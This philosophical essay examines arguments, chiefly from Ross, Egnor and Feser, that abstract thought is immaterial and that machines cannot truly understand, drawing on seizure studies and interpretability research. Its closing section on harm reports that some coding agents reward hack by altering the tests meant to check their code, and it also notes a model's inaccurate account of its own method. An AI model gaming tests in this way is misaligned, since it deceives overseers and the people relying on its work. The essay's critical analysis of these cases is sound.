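Ross's own argument from infinity is more careful. He argues that a brain with finitely many states could not understand every theorem of arithmetic. He accepts that people do not pass through infinitely many thoughts one after another, but says they have a "selective infinite capacity", meaning that no theorem, and no sentence of any human language, is beyond their understanding because of its subject matter. A rule for writing numerals doesn't answer this argument, because writing a theorem down is not the same as understanding it.

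Since Ross sets aside the length of theorems and differences in intelligence, a physicalist can fairly ask for the same allowance for machines. With enough memory, a calculator could also add numbers of any size. Ross would reply that the calculator was never definitely adding, but that reply relies on his main argument rather than the one about infinity.

### Seizures and electrodes

Egnor's best-known medical evidence comes from Wilder Penfield, a twentieth-century neurosurgeon who treated epilepsy by operating on patients while they were awake. Egnor writes in Mind Matters (2021) that Penfield operated on more than a thousand patients this way, stimulating different parts of the brain with an electrode hundreds of times in each operation. Penfield could make them see flashes, feel tingling, raise an arm, relive a memory or feel intense fear, but he never evoked an abstract thought.

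Egnor says that the same is true of epileptic seizures, in which brain cells discharge uncontrollably. In Mind Matters' *Brain vs. Mind* (2025) he writes that he has treated thousands of patients and that there are no arithmetic, logic or philosophy seizures. He had argued in 2019 that if materialism were true, most seizures that start in the cerebral cortex should produce abstract thoughts, because most of the cortex consists of association areas, to which materialists attribute such thoughts. This assumes that seizures start roughly evenly across the cortex, but they don't. In adults, they start especially often in the temporal lobe.

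In the Peaceful Science forum discussion *Michael Egnor: The Evidence against Materialism*, the psychiatrist Faizal Ali objected that intellectual seizures do occur. He cited a case of what neurologists call *forced thinking*, in which a 50-year-old woman kept having the thought "I have something that I must do". She knew there was nothing she had to do, but she couldn't stop thinking it, and an electrode recorded abnormal discharges while the thought persisted.

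In *Do "forced thinking" seizures show that abstract thought is a material thing?* (2019), Egnor replied that the woman's anxiety about things to do was emotional and concrete. He said a real intellectual seizure would be something like forced mathematics, with no emotional content or reference to a physical object or act. He added that an abstract thought during a seizure might be the patient's response to the seizure rather than part of it.

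That last point is reasonable, but he applies a stricter standard here than he does elsewhere. His 2025 examples of simple abstract thoughts include "dogs are better than cats" and "snow is great for skiing", which refer to physical things and express a preference. The woman's thought was about an obligation, with no particular task in mind. It seems no less abstract than a thought about skiing.

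Electrodes have also evoked thoughts of this kind. *Intrusive Thoughts Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation during Stereo-Electroencephalography* (Popa, Donos and colleagues, 2016) describes three cases in which stimulating the prefrontal region evoked an intrusive thought. The paper calls such thoughts "intellectual auras" when they come with seizures. None of these patients was made to do algebra, but the cases show that stimulation can evoke more than sensations, movements, memories and emotions.

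Ali's other objection was that abstract thought is too complicated for a crude discharge to produce. He compares stimulating the brain to jabbing at a piano with two fingers, and a seizure to hitting all the keys with a plank, neither of which will produce a Beethoven concerto, in a passage that Egnor quotes in Mind Matters' *Can Materialism Explain Abstract Thought?* Egnor (2019), in *A Materialist Neuroscientist Continues the Argument with Himself*, accused Ali of saying that intellectual seizures exist and then explaining why they don't. Although Ali worded his argument carelessly, he could consistently hold that seizures sometimes produce a simple thought but never a proof.

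Egnor's 2025 reply is stronger. He argues that complexity alone can't explain the difference, because "One plus one is two" is a simple thought, while some patients do complicated things during a seizure, such as undressing or operating machinery. Still, a thought that is simple to state may not be simple for a brain to produce. Thoughts are also harder to detect than behaviour. Anyone in the room can see a patient undressing, but only the patient can report a thought, and patients lose awareness in the seizures that involve this complicated behaviour.

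Egnor also argues that if abstract thought depended on delicate connections, cutting them should destroy it. Yet patients could still reason normally after surgeons cut the link between the two halves of their brains, and some patients in a vegetative state show signs of understanding. Ali answered that the operation cuts one bundle of fibres and leaves each half largely able to work by itself. The evidence that the vegetative patients understand anything is brain activity that researchers detected with a scanner, which is a strange basis for saying that thought does not come from the brain.

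The debate has since turned to free will. Benjamin Libet, a neuroscientist, found brain signals that came before people were aware of deciding to move, but he found none before a last-moment decision not to move, or veto. Egnor takes this as evidence that the veto is immaterial, but Libet's failure to find a signal is not strong evidence that there was none. In *ID advocate Michael Egnor defends free will, misleads his audience*, Coyne (2026) pointed to a later study in which brain activity did predict whether people would hold back.

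Arithmetic involves the brain closely enough to set off seizures in some people. *Reflex Epilepsy*, a medical review, lists calculation, chess and abstract reasoning among the triggers of a rare form of epilepsy, and reports that longer and harder calculations provoke seizures more readily. Egnor can accept this, since he agrees that people normally need their brains to reason.

Egnor had written that research shows no correlation between abstract thought and brain activity, but recordings from single brain cells contradict him. *Recruitment of the premotor cortex during arithmetic operations by the monkey* reports cells in monkeys that responded to addition and subtraction. It also cites earlier recordings from the human medial temporal lobe, in which neurons' activity depended on the arithmetic rule a person was applying, whatever the notation. Egnor might say that the cells only help people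 see or picture the symbols, but then their activity should have changed with the notation. He can still maintain that the activity is necessary but not sufficient for arithmetic. Ross would add that the firing of those cells, like the currents in a calculator, fits addition and some variant of quus equally well.

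## Whether a machine can follow one definite rule, and what follows for AI

A physicalist need not accept that a calculator's currents, or the firing of brain cells, fit addition and some variant of quus equally well. Even if everything the calculator has done so far fits both, its construction also determines what it would do if someone pressed other keys, and Ross has to account for those facts too.

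### What the machine would do

Ross pointed out that a machine computing 2 + 3 at noon cannot also compute 7 + 8 at noon. The physicalist answers that it doesn't have to. A glass that nobody drops is still fragile because of the way its molecules hold together. Similarly, an engineer who knows the circuits can work out what the calculator would have shown for 7 + 8. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the machine's complete physical state fixes its output for every input, even when it breaks down. If a worn wire would burn out during 68 + 57 and leave a 5 on the display, someone with a detailed enough description of the machine, including the wire, could predict the 5.

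So the physical facts do seem to pick out one function, but it is an odd one. An eight-digit calculator would show the correct sum up to 99,999,999 and an error message for anything larger, except that it would show 5 wherever the wire would fail. We would normally say that the calculator adds, runs out of digits and sometimes breaks. But if its function is simply whatever it would do, it can never get a sum wrong. The physicalist can appeal instead to what it would do with endless digits and perfect parts. But one could extend the machine so that it kept giving sums, or so that it gave 5 from some point on, and preferring the first extension assumes that it is an adding machine.

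This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a calculator's construction makes it *add*. It is less clearly a defence of Ross's premise that no physical process is determinate among incompossible functions, because the odd function is still one function and excludes the others. Ross could reply that picking out even this function depends on somebody's decision about what counts as an input. A calculator behaves differently in a freezer or under a hammer, and nothing in physics makes a key press an input and a hammer blow interference. That may be right, but it is a further argument, separate from quus.

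Peter Dillard chose a simpler device, the logic gate. An and-gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, and an or-gate outputs 1 if at least one is. Two inputs have only four possible combinations, so anyone can test them all. Feser answers that whether a circuit is an and-gate or a faulty gate of another kind still depends on what its designer intended. He could have added that the same circuit is an and-gate if high voltage stands for 1 and an or-gate if low voltage does. The physicalist can reply that the circuit does the same thing to the voltages either way. That leaves open what, if anything, makes a voltage stand for something.

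### Faults without a designer

Hearts also malfunction, although no engineer designed them. Many physicalists explain this by natural selection. They say a heart is for pumping blood because pumping helped earlier animals with hearts survive. If brains have mechanisms that evolved for reasoning, a mistake is a failure to do what the mechanism is for, regardless of anyone's intentions.

In reply, Feser borrows an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose dogs evolved a brain structure that helps them get meat. A dog will be just as satisfied with a vegetable protein that looks, smells and tastes the same. Selection favoured whatever led to successful eating, so nothing makes the structure represent meat rather than "food with this smell". The same goes for arithmetic, since no ancestor gained anything from getting trillion-digit sums right. A physicalist can answer that selection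 acts on mechanisms, and that a general mechanism for adding may be simpler than one that changes its behaviour at some very large number.

Thomists have their own difficulty here, because they believe natural things have built-in ends. Dillard asked whether a match's tendency to produce flame might count as a determinate physical process. Feser answers that material things only approximate the general forms we abstract from them, and that a thing can point at something without pointing at one definite thing, as ambiguous words do. His answer is consistent, but it means that the remark about designers, which works well against calculators, is much weaker against brains.

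### Mitosis and schmitosis

Dillard also objected that Ross confuses a limit on our evidence with a fact about the world. He later illustrated this with mitosis, in which a cell's nucleus divides into two, each with an exact copy of the chromosomes. He invented a process called *schmitosis*, which matches mitosis for some huge number of divisions and then produces different chromosomes. Everything cells have ever done fits both. Yet nobody concludes that there is no fact about which process cells undergo, or that mitosis is immaterial.

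Feser grants for the sake of argument that mitosis may be physical without being reducible to chemistry, as an Aristotelian would expect of living things. He objects that mitosis has no meaning, whereas Ross was concerned with determinate meaning. But Ross's premise covers every physical process, and his own examples include falling stones, which have no meaning either. If a cell is definitely undergoing mitosis and not schmitosis, then a physical process is determinate between incompatible forms. Feser could say that the cell only approximates mitosis, but then he should not grant that there is a fact in favour of mitosis. He could instead restrict the premise to meaning, but then he would need a separate reason to think that nothing physical has a definite meaning.

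### How an immaterial mind would settle on addition

Even if Ross is right about matter, calling the mind immaterial does not explain how it comes to mean plus and not quus. David Papineau raised a version of this problem in his 2021 debate with Egnor, asking why immaterial "mind stuff" should point to Lima and not to the first planet of Alpha Centauri (Mind Matters, *Egnor vs. Papineau, Round 4*). Egnor objected to the description of the tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas as magic.

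Papineau thinks that brain states get their meaning from their relations to the world, much as the word "red" does not get its meaning from the shapes of its letters. On this view, a brain state meaning that Lima is the capital of Peru and another meaning that Peru is in South America can together cause a third, meaning that Lima is in South America. The causes are physical, but the third state's meaning follows from the meanings of the first two. The philosopher Brian Leftow has similarly suggested that a brain and its surroundings might together determine what a thought is about. Feser replies that a brain and its surroundings are like a larger machine, and one can still ask whether its next output is a correct sum or a malfunction.

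On the problem of the immaterial mind, Feser says critics wrongly assume that someone must attach content to a mental state. In his view, concepts are signs that are nothing apart from what they are about. He supports this view with an argument from the philosophers Francis Parker and Henry Veatch. They argue that a written word is distinct from its meaning, so people explain words with other signs, as dictionaries do. If every sign were like that, the explaining would never end, so there must be signs that simply are their meanings.

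The argument establishes that interpretation has to stop somewhere, but not that it stops at something immaterial. Papineau would say it stops at causal relations that nobody needs to interpret. A physicalist might even say that certain brain states just are thoughts of addition, with no further explanation. Feser would object that a brain state also has a chemical nature, so it cannot be only a meaning. But he still has to explain how a human being comes to have a state that is only a meaning.

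### Whether brains break the laws of physics

Papineau also pressed his objection that physical forces seem to leave souls nothing to do when people move. He asked Egnor whether some matter in the brain moves in ways that contemporary physics cannot explain, and Egnor said, "Oh yes, absolutely." Papineau replied that Egnor should tell the physicists, who could win a Nobel Prize just by looking inside people's skulls. Egnor had asked how anyone gets logic out of grey matter, which is a fair question but does not answer Papineau's.

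The challenge applies to addition. When a woman writes 125, nerve signals move her hand. If physics fully accounts for those signals, she would have written 125 whatever else was going on in her mind. If it does not, careful measurement should reveal a discrepancy, and nobody has found one. In Mind Matters' *Neuroscience, Free Will, and the Soul*, Egnor says experiments by the physicist Alain Aspect and others have refuted determinism, at least locally. But quantum physics still predicts how often each outcome should occur, so a will that regularly pushed the outcomes one way would change those frequencies.

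Feser avoids Egnor's commitment by suggesting that the brain process and the act of intellect might be the material and formal causes of a single event, as ink and wording both belong to one written sentence. On that view, there are no strange movements to look for.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Present language models learn to add during training, without anyone programming in a rule for addition. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which includes a study of how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59. They looked for "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable, and altered them to see how the output changed.

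They found that the model used two parallel routes. One estimated the total at around 92. The other worked out only the last digit, with a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activating a feature for totals ending in 5. Together the two routes gave 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. The last-digit feature also became active in text that contained no sum, such as when the model had to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number.

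In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that three smaller models add differently. These models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by something like turning the hands of a clock.

The physicalist can draw several arguments from this. The answer 95 rules out quus as Kripke defined it, because 59 is above the threshold. More importantly, a machine that switched to 5 at some higher threshold would need a mechanism for switching, which researchers can look for. The last-digit feature also works whatever the other digits are, as one would expect if the system had learned part of a rule and not just a list of answers.

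Ross would say that "ends in 5" is the researchers' description. The same activity also fits a function that differs from addition only for numbers too long for the model to read. Models also get long sums wrong, and the activity alone doesn't determine whether those answers are mistakes in addition or correct values of another function. The physicalist can appeal to training, which adjusted the model according to how well it predicted text in which people mostly add correctly. This gives a standard of error that doesn't depend on a programmer having a rule in mind. Feser could reply, as he did about the dog, that a finite amount of text always fits some rival function as well as it fits addition.

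The model's false account of its own method shows that its explanations are an unreliable guide to what it does. Some will also take the false account as a sign of mimicry, but a person could add 36 and 59 by estimating the total and checking the last digit, and Ross himself counts a pupil with a poor method as adding.

Later work bears on Ross's remark that machines handle only signals, which people read as numerals. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (October 2025), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line of text. The model keeps track of how many characters it has written and compares that with the width of the line. No numeral for this count appears in the text, so the model uses the count without anyone reading it. Ross could still call the count a signal, but he could not say that it tracks a number only because a user interprets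 it that way.

### From brains to computers

Egnor applies the argument from determinacy to brains. His May 2025 article in Mind Matters never mentions computers. In the June 2025 podcast, the host promises to discuss what separates a human from a machine, but the conversation ends before they do. Egnor's 2018 case against thinking machines rests on aboutness instead. It was Richard Stevens, a lawyer and Discovery Institute fellow, who extended the argument of *The Immortal Mind* to AI, writing in *Brain Surgeon Shows Why AI Can Never Become Human* (Mind Matters, 2025) that it "can be used to show" that an AI mimicking a brain has no mind.

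Stevens draws on the book's medical cases rather than on Ross. He says patients can still reason after surgeons divide their brains, whereas a computer that loses hardware loses functions. In Mind Matters' *Exploring the Immaterial Mind* (2025), Egnor similarly imagines a computer that still works after someone cuts it in half with a chainsaw. But engineers often remove a large share of a neural network's connections with little loss of performance, so surviving damage is not a sign of an immaterial mind.

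Applying Ross's argument to computers on Egnor's behalf is therefore a reconstruction, but an easy one, because Egnor's premise covers everything material and Ross's own examples were machines. The argument would show that nothing wholly physical thinks in a determinate form, but not that a machine could never also have an immaterial power. To rule that out, Egnor needs his separate claim that an artifact has no nature of its own from which such a power could come.

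### Two other cases against machine understanding

In *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI* (2025), the philosopher Angus Menuge, also without relying on Ross, lists five things he thinks language models will probably never have: insight into why a truth is true, awareness of what following a set of instructions leads to, free will, knowledge of necessary truths, and a kind of creativity that goes beyond recombining old material.

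Modus ponens is his main example. A model may learn the rule, but if engineers retrained it on bad arguments, it would learn a bad rule just as readily. A student who has understood the proof that modus ponens is valid will not give up the rule after months of hearing fallacies. The comparison isn't quite fair, because retraining changes the model's internal connections, and a drastic enough change to the student's brain might make her give up the rule too. A closer comparison would present a trained model with fallacies and see whether it accepts them.

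Menuge also says that people can notice an infinite loop and leave it, while a machine needs outside help. A colleague's index had the entries "Infinite loop: see vicious circle" and "Vicious circle: see infinite loop", and readers got the joke. A language model that reads these entries doesn't get stuck either, because it processes them as text rather than running them as steps in its program. The loops do little to support Menuge's deeper claim that the model isn't conscious.

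Feser makes a simpler case in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, where he compares AI to stage magic. However good the illusionists Penn and Teller become, they will not be doing real magic, because they use only sleight of hand and similar tricks. AI programs, he says, respond to the physical properties of symbols and not to their meanings, so better programs only produce better simulations.

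But brain cells also respond only to physical properties, such as voltages and chemicals. If that were enough to rule out understanding in machines, it would be enough to rule it out in people too, unless something besides the brain does the understanding. Feser believes that something does, but showing this requires an argument like Ross's, and the comparison with magic isn't enough.

### What an AI proof can and cannot show

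In November 2026 an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. Neuroskeptic (2026) writes in *AI and Human Self-Understanding* that the machine is "just a set of computer programs" and has no metaphysical mystery about it, but that it has still awed leading mathematicians.

The proof counts against Menuge's prediction that there are limits on what machines can create, though he could ask whether the proof needed any really new concepts. It does not count against Ross, who never said that machines would fail. On his view, machines get answers the way puppets walk, however long the proof. Even if every line is correct, the machine's activity will still fit both valid inference and some rival form that differs in cases that never come up.

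Feser says that denying intelligence to AI is a conceptual point about its methods, not a hypothesis to weigh against the evidence. That is a legitimate kind of claim, since measurement can't refute a proof in geometry either. But then a machine's failures can't count as evidence any more than its successes can, so Feser weakens his own case when he mentions that AI programs can be "tripped up" and so reveal that they don't understand.

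A physicalist will add that nothing other people do shows that they reason in a definite form either. Dillard asked how we know what anyone else means if thoughts are immaterial and we observe only bodies. Feser correctly answers that everyone faces the problem of other minds, and Thomists can say that other people, unlike machines, share our nature. Still, the physicalist can reasonably conclude that a difference that never affects any answer does not help us predict what machines will be able to do.

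### Malice and harm

Egnor concluded in 2018 that machines "will never become malevolent and harm mankind". He wrote that people may use machines maliciously or carelessly, as they do cars, but the malice or carelessness is in the driver. Salvo's *Cannot Compute* similarly argues that if AI does anything evil, either a human will be at the controls or it will be an accident, caused by careless programming or "unforeseen circumstances".

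Egnor's sentence joins two claims, one about malice and one about harm. Malice requires a will, so if machines have no will, they can't be malicious. They could still do harm, which requires only behaviour, just as a flood can drown people without having a will. Even if everything Ross and Egnor say about the intellect is true, we can't infer anything from it about what a machine will do when people give it a goal, money and access to other computers.

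The comparison with cars also fits present systems badly, because a car does not choose its route, whereas programs called AI agents plan and carry out many steps on their own. Some coding agents have learned to cheat, for example by altering the tests meant to check their code instead of fixing the code. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the agent is rewarded for a task it has not properly done. The behavior can survive further training and carry over to new tasks.

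Egnor could say that these agents don't really cheat, since cheating requires an intention to deceive, and that the people who built and deployed them are responsible for the results. He may be right about both, but neither point helps anyone who relies on the agents' work. Egnor allows that people may unintentionally harm others with machines. With agents like these, that could happen without any user or programmer having chosen the steps that caused the harm.
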